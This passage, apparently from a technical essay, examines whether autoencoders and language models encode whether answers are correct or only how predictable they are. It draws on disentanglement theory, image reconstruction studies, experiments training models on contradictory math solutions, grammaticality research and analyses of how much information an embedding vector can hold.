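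Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that data alone can't guarantee this outcome. Any set of independent, continuously varying factors has infinitely many one-to-one recodings that keep the same distribution but make every entry depend on every factor. A model built on the recoded factors generates exactly the same data, so a method trained only on the data has no basis for selecting the original factors.

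The two-bit texts are a small discrete analogue. One person might toss a coin twice, once to choose the problem and once to choose the answer. Another might use the second toss to decide whether to answer correctly. Both would produce all four texts equally often, so no amount of text would reveal which procedure was used. But if only 5 percent of the answers are wrong, the problem and the answer are no longer independent, while the problem and the error still are. For two bits, unequal frequencies are therefore enough to favor code B, but in the continuous case that Locatello and colleagues consider, the recodings exist for every distribution of the factors.

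Locatello and colleagues also tested how much the training objective matters. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each combination. Method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest was due to the random starting point. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels didn't reliably identify the good models.

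The penalties mostly removed correlations from codes sampled from the encoder's distribution. Researchers usually use the mean of that distribution as the code instead, and the entries of the mean generally remained correlated. So a penalty that favors code B in theory doesn't reliably lead a trained network to something like it.

These results don't rule out that networks find such codes without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data and that a model's inductive biases may favor the desired solution. To apply this argument to whether an answer is correct, a defender of the relational view would have to identify those biases, since the reconstruction loss doesn't supply them.

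Some differences between an autoencoder's possible codes don't affect what a linear probe can read. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives the best possible codes for autoencoders whose encoder and decoder are both linear. These codes are unique only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, which mixes a code's entries without losing information. A linear probe can undo the mixing, so it can read the same properties from all of them. But this mixing cannot turn code A into code B, because m is not a linear function of p and a. An encoder needs a nonlinear step to compute m, and using one for this purpose does not lower a plain reconstruction loss.

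### When correctness makes no difference to the loss

The relational view is strongest when the code has little space, answers usually follow from problems, and errors are uncommon but do occur. Changing any of these conditions can remove the reason to store a correctness flag. Two other conditions, involving the network and the length of the text, can also remove it.

Spare capacity most directly removes the advantage of a relational code. The 6.03 bits that such a code saves per text in the modulo-100 collection are useful only if they can store other information. If the code can already hold every problem and every answer, the saved bits go unused and the reconstructed text is no better.

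Answers may also be unrelated to their problems. In the modulo-100 collection this happens at an error rate of 0.99, when the right answer and each of the 99 wrong values all appear in 1 percent of the texts, as if the answers had been drawn uniformly at random. The flag has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and naming the error takes 6.56 bits on average. The total is 6.64 bits, exactly the number needed to store the answer without looking at the problem, so the flag saves nothing. It could still mark the rare right answers, which might interest a human reader, but it would not help compression. If every answer were wrong, the problem would become slightly useful again, because it would rule out one value in a hundred and save 0.01 bits. With one-bit answers, the saving disappears at an error rate of one half, which is why codes A and B tie when all four texts are equally frequent.

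An autoencoder can rely heavily on the relation between problem and answer without having any reason to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If every answer in the training collection is right, the problem determines the answer completely, so the code can omit the answer and save all 6.64 bits. A flag for correctness would have the same value in every text and therefore zero entropy, and the decoder could assume that every answer is right. An autoencoder trained on such a collection might well turn "37 + 45 = 83" into "37 + 45 = 82", because training never required it to preserve a wrong answer. Someone could then detect the mistake by comparing the input with the copy, but not by applying a probe to the code, which would be the same for both texts.

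The relation may also require more computation than the network can do, and then a flag saves nothing. Even a relation the network can compute may be hard to learn. In the modulo-100 collection, X alone provides no information about the answer, because Y can shift the sum to any value. The same is true of Y alone, so a network that uses only one of the two numbers saves nothing. The network can make partial progress by combining the last digits of both, which determine the last digit of the right answer. In a collection without errors, that saves 3.32 bits. But even this step requires combining two parts of the problem correctly, while copying the answer works from the start.

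Finally, the answer may be a tiny share of the tokens that the loss counts. Suppose a 500-token text ends with a sum modulo 100, and each token takes 4 bits on average to store. The text then takes 2,000 bits, and the relation between problem and answer can save at most 6.03 of them, about 0.3 percent. This gives the network a small incentive to encode the relation, but with limited capacity and training time, it can often lower its loss more by getting better at names, punctuation or common phrases.

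### What reconstruction neglects in images

Research on images shows how poorly a code can capture information that accounts for only a small share of the loss. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split images into components, ranked these by how much of the variation in pixel values they explain, and trained classifiers to name the object in images that kept only some of the components. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, classifiers reached 45 percent accuracy with the top components, which explain 90 percent of the variation, and 55 percent with the bottom components, which explain only 20 percent (the two sets overlap).

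An autoencoder trained on pixel errors learns the top components first because they reduce the loss most. Balestriero and LeCun found that it learns the bottom ones exponentially more slowly, which would explain why classifiers that use its codes keep improving long after the rebuilt images look good. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification was small for pictures without a background and grew with finer categories and more realistic scenes.

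They also found a counterpart to codes A and B in trained networks. They trained pairs of otherwise identical autoencoders, giving class labels to only one of each pair. On a dataset with ten classes, both could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and new images, while the accuracy of a classifier reading their codes ranged from 50 percent to almost 90 percent. A more informative code could therefore reconstruct the images equally well, but training only on reconstruction didn't produce it.

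The comparison with sums has limits. Pixel error weighs a feature by how much it changes the pixel values, so a large patch of sky can count for more than the bird in front of it. Cross-entropy doesn't weigh tokens by their size on the page, so writing "83" for "82" adds as much to the loss as any other mistake made with the same confidence. An answer therefore gets little weight only if it makes up a small part of a long text, and in a text of five tokens it is one fifth of what the loss counts. Balestriero and LeCun leave language to future work.

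Extra capacity also helps with images in a way that it wouldn't help with correctness. They conclude that a large enough autoencoder will eventually include the features that matter for recognition, because a perfect copy requires the bottom components too. Those features are part of the image, whereas correctness is a relation between two parts of a text. A code can preserve both parts perfectly, as code A does, without making the relation any easier to read.

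As with text, the choice of corruption matters for images. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for linear autoencoders, adding Gaussian noise to the input doesn't change how well a classifier can use the code, whereas hiding parts of the image can help. The benefit depended on the data and the size of the hidden patches, and on handwritten Arabic digits most kinds of masking made the code less useful to the classifier.

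Later work has narrowed the criticism of reconstruction. Van Assel, Balestriero and colleagues compare it with joint embedding, which trains a network to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image without rebuilding any pixels. In their linear analysis, reconstruction is preferable when the data's irrelevant features are weak, because it then depends less on carefully chosen alterations, while joint embedding is preferable when those features are strong. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) and *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still associate reconstruction or masked prediction with low-level features, though the second paper also describes newer methods that combine reconstruction with joint embedding.

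The best evidence on the other side comes from *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its model, Pixio, learned from two billion web images by filling in hidden blocks of pixels. The paper compares Pixio with DINOv3, a leading model that has about a third more parameters and was trained without pixel reconstruction. Pixio had an average error of 0.268 when estimating distances in indoor photographs, against 0.320 for DINOv3. It also did better in most tests of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, and about equally well in dividing images into labeled regions. DINOv3 did better when a linear probe was used to classify the objects in ImageNet photographs, although Yang and colleagues note that its training data included ImageNet images.

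In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the pixel objective and changed only the decoder. When they increased its depth from 8 to 32 layers, the share of ImageNet photographs that a simple nearest-neighbor comparison of codes classified correctly rose from 35.3 to 55.8 percent. They suggest that a shallow decoder can't produce the pixels on its own, so the encoder's last layers help produce them instead of representing what the image shows. A wider decoder with 16 layers brought similar gains, but one that was both wider and 32 layers deep gave poor results, perhaps because it did work that the encoder should have done. The same reconstruction objective can thus produce codes that are much easier or harder to read, depending on the decoder.

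## The case that only predictability is encoded

Suppose that half the texts in a collection give X + Y modulo 100 as the answer and the other half give a number one higher, so that "37 + 45 = 82" and "37 + 45 = 83" are equally common. The first answer is correct if "+" means addition, and the second is correct if the people who wrote the texts used "+" to mean "add, then add one". An autoencoder trained on these texts ends up with the same loss, weights and codes under either meaning, because the texts are the same, so nothing in it can depend on which answers are correct.

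Correctness can therefore affect the codes only through a pattern it leaves in the texts. On the third view, this pattern is how likely each answer is given its problem. A decoder needs fewer bits for an answer it predicts than for one it doesn't, so an encoder with limited capacity can benefit from distinguishing expected answers from unexpected ones, whether or not the expected ones are correct.

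### One way to be right and 99 ways to be wrong

Each wrong answer can be unlikely even if wrong answers are common as a group. When random errors make up half of the modulo-100 collection, a right answer takes 1 bit to encode and each wrong one takes 7.63. The gap of 6.63 bits is log₂ 99, because there are 99 possible wrong answers.

More generally, if a fraction e of the answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over k values, a right answer takes −log₂(1 − e) bits to encode and each wrong one takes −log₂(e/k). The right answer remains the most likely single answer as long as e is less than k/(k + 1). This limit is 99 percent with 99 possible errors, 80 percent with four, and 50 percent with one.

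| Wrong answers in the collection | Bits for a right answer | Bits for each wrong answer | Average bits for the answer, given the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, spread over 99 values | 0.07 | 10.95 | 0.62 |
| 50%, spread over 99 values | 1.00 | 7.63 | 4.31 |
| 50%, spread over 4 values | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 50%, always the same value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80%, always the same value | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

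The spread of errors also affects what a model writes when it always picks its most probable continuation. Krestnikov trained language models with 86 million parameters on collections in which half the solutions were wrong, then tested them on 500 problems. Models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of the problems, and models trained with systematic errors solved 35.5 percent. Krestnikov notes that the right answer can be the most probable one more often without gaining any probability, because the wrong answers split the remaining probability among themselves.

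### When the errors follow a rule

In the collection that opened this section, every wrong answer is exactly one too high. The right answer and the wrong one each take 1 bit to encode, and neither their frequencies nor their code lengths indicate which is true. Using the relation between problem and answer still saves 5.64 bits per text, compared with 2.33 when the same number of errors are random.

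A code for this collection has to contain the problem and one more bit that specifies which of the two possible answers to write. That bit could record whether the given answer is correct. It could instead record whether the answer is even or odd, because one of the right answer and its wrong neighbor is always even and the other odd. With the second code, the decoder adds X and Y, writes the sum if its parity matches the bit, and otherwise writes the next number. Both codes take 14.29 bits per text and allow perfect reconstruction.

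A linear probe can read correctness directly from the first code. Suppose the second code stores X and Y as plain numbers next to the even-or-odd bit. Right and wrong answers are each even half the time, and neither X nor Y is related to whether the answer is right. A logistic regression can do no better than predicting 50 percent for every text, so the usable information about correctness is zero. In the earlier example with one-bit problems and rare errors, measuring the entries of the code separately gave the correctness flag an advantage. The flag has no such advantage here, because both versions of the extra bit take one full bit.

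If the same error appears in 80 percent of the texts, the error takes 0.32 bits and the right answer takes 2.32. A code that stores a flag for expected answers and describes the exceptions would then store the right answers as exceptions. Across several subjects, a single "expected" flag would group right answers in subjects where most people are right with wrong answers in subjects where most people share a mistake. This would not impair decoding, since the decoder would output its most probable answer in both cases.

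Real texts contain errors of this kind. One of Krestnikov's false rules expands a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac, a familiar mistake in school algebra. Common misconceptions outside mathematics have the same structure, because many people give the same wrong answer to the same question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of training text contain many factual errors, which base models, trained only to predict text, may replicate. It adds that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction has no such later stage, so it would have to learn any resistance to popular mistakes from the texts themselves.

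### Networks trained on contradictory solutions

The calculations so far assume a decoder that exactly matches the frequencies in its data. Real networks might still favor correct answers, for instance because correct procedures are easier to learn. Krestnikov tested this in a single-author preprint, using text-predicting models rather than autoencoders.

The main corpus contains a correct and a wrong step-by-step solution to each of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the version with random errors, the wrong solution contains a plausible slip in one step, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the version with systematic errors, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule.

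For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could produce and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to a complete solution after reading the problem. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus has a share of exactly 50 percent, however many wrong solutions are possible (12 on average for the random errors).

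Researchers had usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which favors the correct answer whenever errors can take several forms. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models exceeded the 50 percent baseline by 9.0 points when all wrong solutions counted. They exceeded it by 27.6 points when only the wrong solution in the corpus counted, and by 37.4 points on the usual measure, the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks the correct solution higher. The pairwise measures thus overstated the models' preference for correct solutions three- to fourfold.

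| Parameters | Share of the correct solution, random errors | Share, systematic errors | Share, systematic errors, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Small models have low values with random errors because they spread much of their probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, all of which count against the correct one. The low values therefore don't indicate that these models favor wrong answers as such. With systematic errors, each problem has only one wrong solution, which was on average about half a character shorter than the correct one. Shorter texts tend to get more probability, which explains most of the shortfall below 50 percent.

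At 86 million parameters, the models modestly favored correct solutions over random errors but did not favor them over errors that followed a consistent false rule. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared with only a correct or only a wrong solution, gave nearly the same results at that size, 59.4 percent for random errors and 50.1 percent for systematic ones. In a later series of models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent for random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent for systematic ones.

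Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, such as writing "Japan" for every "France". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs assigned higher probability to the original in 46 to 49 percent of new pairs. A pairwise test is valid here because each paragraph has only one altered version. Consistent replacement preserves which names appear together, so the false paragraphs are about as predictable as the true ones.

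When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models followed it. The smallest models ranked the wrong solution higher in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of solutions were wrong, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent were wrong. This matches the calculation for the shared mistake, where the right answer has the higher loss.

One result from the experiment with tables of offsets doesn't fit. With a one-entry table, the false rule added the same constant to the first multiplication of each problem and left the rest of the solution correct. This rule was as consistent as the others and produced one wrong solution per problem, almost the same length as the right one. Yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation. The correct steps elsewhere in the solutions may have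 made the altered multiplication harder to learn, but nobody has tested this. As long as this exception stands, one can't say that networks treat every consistent false rule the same as the truth.

Frequencies alone don't explain the results for random errors either. In another test, each problem came with one correct solution and four different random errors, so each wrong solution was as common as the right one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20 percent, but 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1 percent. A plausible reason is that the correct procedure applies to thousands of other problems, while learning one random error doesn't help with any others. Predictability must therefore depend on what a network can generalize from one problem to another, not just on how often a string follows a particular problem.

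### Errors that a network can learn to predict

If predictability determines which answers a network favors, making the same errors easier to predict should reduce the share of the correct answer. Krestnikov tested this by changing how wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. The wrong result of a multiplication was the true product plus one of ten numbers in a table, and a selector, which was a fixed function of the problem, determined which number was added.

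In the easiest condition, the selector was the last digit of one number in the problem. In two harder conditions, it was the last digit of the sum of two or three such digits. Another condition used all the numbers in the problem to choose from the full list of possible errors, and no model learned this selector. In a comparison corpus, the errors were drawn at random. Krestnikov scored all these conditions against the same list of about 17.5 wrong answers per problem, so differences in the number of possible errors couldn't inflate the result.

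| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By all the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer's share fell by 11.5 points when the model could learn which error to expect. It also fell at every model size tested up to 3.08 billion parameters. At that size, the share was 56.6 percent against random errors and 43.7 percent against easily predicted ones.

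When Krestnikov counted only the wrong answer that the selector had picked, the correct answer had 65.1 percent, so the 43.4 percent share doesn't show that the model preferred the predictable error to the truth. The share was lower because the model also put probability on wrong answers that the selector hadn't picked. A model that is less sure of its arithmetic would produce the same pattern, and the two corpora didn't contain identical problems, so they may have taught arithmetic unequally well. Still, in the condition that no model learned, the correct answer did as well as it did against random errors, even though the errors followed a rule as strictly as those in the easiest condition. An error that is predictable in principle therefore behaves like a systematic error only if the network can work out the rule.

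Errors can therefore be systematic for a large network and random for a small one. In an autoencoder, the same limit determines which wrong answers the decoder can predict and which ones the code has to specify.

The first version of Krestnikov's preprint claimed more, that models penalize a false system for the extra bits needed to record which rule applies. The main evidence was an experiment in which the corpus used one of several false rules, chosen at random, for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the proportion of pairs in which the model ranked the correct solution higher rose from 47 to 79 percent. But the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9 percent with one rule to 47.8 percent with two. The proportion of pairs rose because two wrong solutions divided the probability that one had held before.

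In the experiment with tables of offsets, the share of correct answers rose to 71.8 percent with the longest table, but only when the other possible wrong answers were left out of the count. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for correct answers grows with the length of the false rule's description. The preprint also no longer claims that models disfavor the truth when errors are systematic, or that they prefer correct answers to random errors at every model size.

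The first of these withdrawals matters for the relational view. True rules are often simpler than false ones, so if networks reliably learned the simpler rule, the codes would contain some information about correctness even where truth and error were equally common. These experiments don't rule this out, but they no longer provide evidence for it.

### The parallel dispute about grammar

Linguists have long argued about a similar question, whether a sentence's probability indicates if it is grammatical. Most sentences people write are grammatical, just as most answers in many collections are right, but probability and grammaticality are distinct properties. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was very improbable when he coined it, yet speakers recognize it as grammatical.

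Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, explain why probability can't simply replace acceptability, the rating that speakers give a sentence. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rarer word. Longer sentences are also generally less probable than shorter ones. A fixed probability threshold can't define which sentences are grammatical either, because probabilities add up to 1. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a probability of at least 0.01, but a language has no limit on the number of its grammatical sentences.

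The same problem arises with sums if some are more common than others. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, with random errors, and one sum occurs in 1 percent of the texts while another occurs in one text in a million. A particular wrong answer to the common sum then appears in about one text in 20,000, while the right answer to the rare sum appears in one in two million. A code that recorded only the probability of the whole text would therefore rank many wrong texts above right ones. The third view is plausible only if predictability means the probability of the answer given its problem.

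Lau and colleagues nevertheless think that probability can predict acceptability once it is corrected for irrelevant influences. Their simplest correction divides the logarithm of a sentence's probability by the sentence's length. They trained several kinds of language model on about 100 million words of unannotated text, and the corrected scores correlated well with native speakers' ratings. They conclude that knowledge of grammar may be probabilistic, though they don't claim to have ruled out a grammar that classifies each sentence as either grammatical or ungrammatical.

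In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues challenged the logic of this argument, including its reliance on graded ratings as the standard for judging theories. In *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau replied that acceptability judgments are inherently graded and that models trained on ordinary text predict them with encouraging accuracy. This part of the dispute applies less to correctness, because an answer to a sum is right or wrong whatever people think of it.

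A more recent analysis makes the parallel precise. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, assume that a writer first chooses a message m and then puts it into words, with a small probability ε of making an error. If there are K possible errors at each step, a sentence that expresses m with d errors has a probability of roughly

P(m) × (ε/K)ᵈ

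Each error thus takes log₂(K/ε) bits to encode. With ε = 0.05 and K = 99, that is 10.95 bits, the same number as a wrong answer takes in the modulo-100 collection with 5 percent errors. The message corresponds to the problem, and K is the number of possible wrong answers.

On this account, probability is informative only when one compares sentences with the same message. GPT-2, an early language model, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two sentences in each English pair differed only slightly, and the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80 percent of the time.

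When Hu and colleagues pooled English sentences without regard to their messages, the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. They measured separation as the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separation never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

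None of this requires a model to represent grammaticality separately from probability. Li and Kim (2026) looked for such a separate representation in 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Their probe was a single direction in a model's internal space, from the average state for ungrammatical sentences to the average state for grammatical ones.

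To separate grammar from probability, researchers built some probes from very improbable grammatical sentences and very probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had picked up only probability should have failed on new sentences. Instead, accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and nearly all the probes that had worked before still worked, except in the smallest models.

This is good evidence against the idea that the models represent only the probability of the whole sentence. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they represent only how predictable a word is given the rest of the sentence, which is the version that matters for problems and answers. The probability of a sentence depends heavily on its message, and Li and Kim didn't separately vary how unexpected the error was in context, so the probes could have been detecting a surprising word. The timing would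 fit this explanation too, because probes detected the violation at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical but not at the word before it.

Another of their results is harder to explain by general surprise. Probes built on one set of grammatical contrasts worked on another in 55.9 percent of cases, but in only 11.2 percent on other kinds of contrast, such as plausible against implausible events or true against false statements. Probes that detected anything unexpected should have transferred more often, since implausible events and false statements are often unexpected too. Language models may therefore represent particular kinds of violation separately. It is unclear whether a bottleneck would preserve that separation. Correctness also differs from grammaticality because it depends on how an answer relates to a problem, not on a single sentence alone.

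### Predictability as a stand-in for correctness

A defender of the compression argument can accept most of this and reply that encoding predictability is good enough. In domains where errors are mostly random, the right answer is the most likely single answer to nearly every problem, so an encoder that marks whether the given answer is the most likely one also marks whether it is right. When half of the modulo-100 texts contain random errors, the given answer is the most likely one exactly when it is right.

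A mark for expected answers can agree closely with correctness even when some subjects contain shared mistakes. Suppose that 90 percent of the texts come from subjects with random errors, and 10 percent from subjects where four texts in five repeat the same mistake and the fifth is right. The mark would match correctness throughout the first group and be wrong throughout the second. A linear probe that reads it would classify 90 percent of all texts correctly, although the code contains no general correctness flag. This would hardly matter to someone who wants to check sums or catch random typing mistakes, but it would matter a great deal to someone who hoped to use the code to find errors that most people make.

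A high probe score on a mixed collection therefore can't show which view is right. Telling them apart would require training the probe on a subject with random errors and testing it on common misconceptions. The probe should still pick out the right answers if the code marks correctness, but should favor the misconceptions if it marks predictability. A second test would vary predictability while keeping correctness fixed, by comparing right answers that nearly everyone gives with right answers that only half of people give.

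Work on language models provides some evidence, but it isn't conclusive. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because models learn by imitating human writing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence. But it also describes a probe trained to pick out falsehoods that people of a particular era believed, whose direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the truth probe. If truth and popularity formed a single scale in the model, the two directions should have been much closer. These models learned from huge, varied collections of text, so their internal states may contain distinctions that an autoencoder trained on short problems would not need to learn.

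The compression argument can also address systematic errors. A false rule can be consistent within one kind of problem and still conflict with other parts of the texts. Someone who always adds one too many will find a mismatch when checking the result by subtraction. A text that contains both the sum and the check then takes extra bits to encode the mismatch, which the true rule avoids.

Krestnikov similarly added checks from other kinds of problem to texts with systematic errors. With the checks, models ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 70.9 percent of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5 percent at 86 million, compared with 47.2 and 51.4 percent without them. Krestnikov measured only pairs here, not the full share, and declines to interpret the fall with size, so the result is preliminary. It suggests that the truth can gain an advantage over a popular mistake when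 the texts contain the consequences of both. Falsehoods can also help to predict one another if they cluster within a text, as in the setting of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025). A text with one problem and one short answer provides neither kind of help, so a consistent error that most people make still takes fewer bits to encode than the correct answer.

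## How tight the bottleneck is and which half of the model predicts

The compression argument holds only if the bottleneck is tight enough to limit what the code can carry, and if the encoder and decoder divide the work so that the code includes whether the answer is correct.

### How much room a vector has

SONAR's code is a vector of 1,024 numbers, which at 32 bits per number holds 32,768 bits. In the modulo-100 collection with 5 percent errors, a problem and its answer take 19.93 bits if the code stores them separately and 13.91 bits if it uses their relation. The vector could hold 1,644 such pairs without using the relation. Even one 32-bit number is too large to constrain how a single pair is stored, because 20 bits are enough to number all one million possible texts, so the code would have to be smaller than that.

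No network can use all of these bits, however. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, a 2026 paper on compressing the output of software tools for AI agents, estimates the capacity of m vectors as

m × d × log₂ B

where d is the number of effective dimensions in each vector and B is the number of levels that the reader can tell apart in each dimension. The figure of 32,768 bits assumes more than four billion levels per number. A decoder would have to write different texts in response to changes in the last binary digit, which training by small adjustments is unlikely to achieve. With only two levels per number, SONAR's vector would hold 1,024 bits. If only 100 dimensions were effective, it would hold 100 bits, still five times what a single sum needs.

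An informal test gives a rough idea of SONAR's tolerance. Its decoding began to fail when random noise reached about half the length of the code vector. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a vector that survives this much noise can carry at most

1,024 × ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.5²) = 1,189 bits

The tolerance varied a lot between texts, so this capacity is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At that capacity, the vector could hold 59 sums stored separately or 85 stored using the relation. A text with 70 sums would fit only if the network used the relation, but a text with one sum would fit either way.

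Ordinary prose fills the vector sooner, since a 500-token text takes 2,000 bits at the rate assumed earlier. The same vector can therefore be too small for a page of prose but have far more capacity than a sum needs. The relational view might still hold for short texts, because the same encoder and decoder handle texts of every length and might keep using shortcuts they learned on long ones, even though the loss on short texts doesn't reward them.

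### What a decoder can read from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured usable capacity without training an encoder. They froze a language model and, for each text, adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced the text from it. Because each vector was optimized for its own text, the results indicate what a decoder can read when the code is nearly as good as possible.

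The input vector of Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so its nominal capacity is 32,768 bits. Kuratov and colleagues compared the model's total cross-entropy on a text with and without the vector. For passages from books, the vector reduced cross-entropy by 2,120 bits on average, about 6.5 percent of the nominal capacity.

How many tokens fit in the vector depends on how predictable they are. With at least 99 percent of tokens correct, the model could reproduce 512 tokens from a book but only 316 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vector reduced cross-entropy by nearly the same amount in both cases, 2,120 bits for books and 2,265 for random words. The larger Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book, a reduction of 4,866 bits, and 792 tokens of random words, a reduction of 4,541 bits. Each model reproduced a text perfectly if the text's cross-entropy without the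 vector was below a threshold specific to that model. For longer texts, the vector removed a roughly constant number of bits.

These results support one step of the compression argument, since the vector's capacity goes to what the decoder can't predict.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a token as correct if the model predicted it after seeing the true preceding tokens. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that this test can be misleading. Vectors that scored about 99 percent on it reproduced less than 1 percent of the text when three Llama models had to continue from their own output. The remaining errors were nearly always in the first two tokens, and they made the text that followed wrong too. Tarasov and colleagues therefore extended the text one token at a time, and only after the model had reconstructed the existing text perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B still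 reached 1,438 tokens on average. Capacity fell when they removed layers from a model, so it depends on the decoder as well as on the vector.

High capacity didn't make the vectors more meaningful. Vectors that reconstructed the same text equally well could lie far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. Adding a vector to a prompt that still contained the original text lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and its performance collapsed almost entirely when it had to write answers. Tarasov and colleagues attribute the reconstruction to "brittle steering" of the model. A trained encoder has less freedom than a separate search for each text, because it computes every code with the same function, but a vector can still hold almost as much information as it has room for without that information being readable.

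### What trained encoders manage to store

Trained encoders use much less of the available space. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, trained an adapted language model to compress texts into 128 vectors, from which an unchanged Llama-7b had to restore or continue the texts. Its restorations of ordinary 512-token texts scored 99.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording.

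Completely random texts of the same length scored 0.2. The 128 vectors have a nominal capacity of more than 8 million bits, while 512 random tokens from Llama's vocabulary contain fewer than 8,000, so the low score can't be due to a lack of nominal capacity. The encoder was trained on ordinary text and probably hadn't learned to encode random texts in a form that Llama could decode.

Ge and colleagues also took ordinary texts and replaced each token with the next one in the vocabulary list. Anyone who knows this rule can undo it, so the altered texts contain no more information than the originals, but their reconstructions had a BLEU score of only 3.5. As with the error rules in Krestnikov's experiments, a regularity helps reconstruction only if the network has learned it.

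When space runs out, the decoder gets unpredictable details wrong first. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, it reconstructed "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves". *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes a 64-vector code that similarly preserved a text's topic and structure but changed words and proper names. The two summands in a sum are like proper names because nothing else in the text reveals them, but a decoder that has both summands can calculate the answer.

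A large vector can carry as little information as a small one if the encoder is weak. *Know Your Limits* found autoencoders relatively inefficient to train even when the code had 128 entries between layers of 512. *Machine-Interpretable Information* (2026) claims that the encoder's number of parameters, rather than the size of the code, limits reconstruction. With a code of 56 vectors, an encoder four times the size of the original reached a loss of 3.19 after 3,000 training steps, while the original was still at about 3.53 after 25,000. This is good evidence that a larger encoder helps, but every run used 56 vectors, so the comparison can't rule out that the size of the code also matters.

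A weak encoder both helps and hurts the case for the relational view. It leaves less usable space, so saving space matters more, but it is also less likely to be able to check a sum.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the code contains both parts of the text and the decoder copies them. In another, the decoder predicts the answer, and the code contains a correction only when the prediction would be wrong. A third is the flag code, in which the encoder checks the answer.

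| Division of work | Code for "37 + 45 = 82" | Code for "37 + 45 = 83" | What a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | (37, 45, 82) | (37, 45, 83) | Nothing about correctness, if errors are symmetric |
| Decoder predicts | (37, 45, no correction) | (37, 45, write 83) | Whether the decoder expected the answer, if all corrections share a common mark |
| Encoder checks | (37, 45, right) | (37, 45, wrong, 1) | Correctness |

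Corrections and correctness flags give the same result as long as the decoder adds correctly. Suppose the decoder fails to carry and predicts 72 for 37 + 45. A code that stores corrections to the decoder's predictions then needs a correction when the answer to reconstruct is 82, which is right, but not when it is 72, which is wrong. A flag marking the answer as right would make this decoder write 72 instead of 82.

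So the loss rewards encoding where a text differs from what the decoder predicts. This matches the third view, except that the relevant predictions are the decoder's, which may differ from the frequencies in the data.

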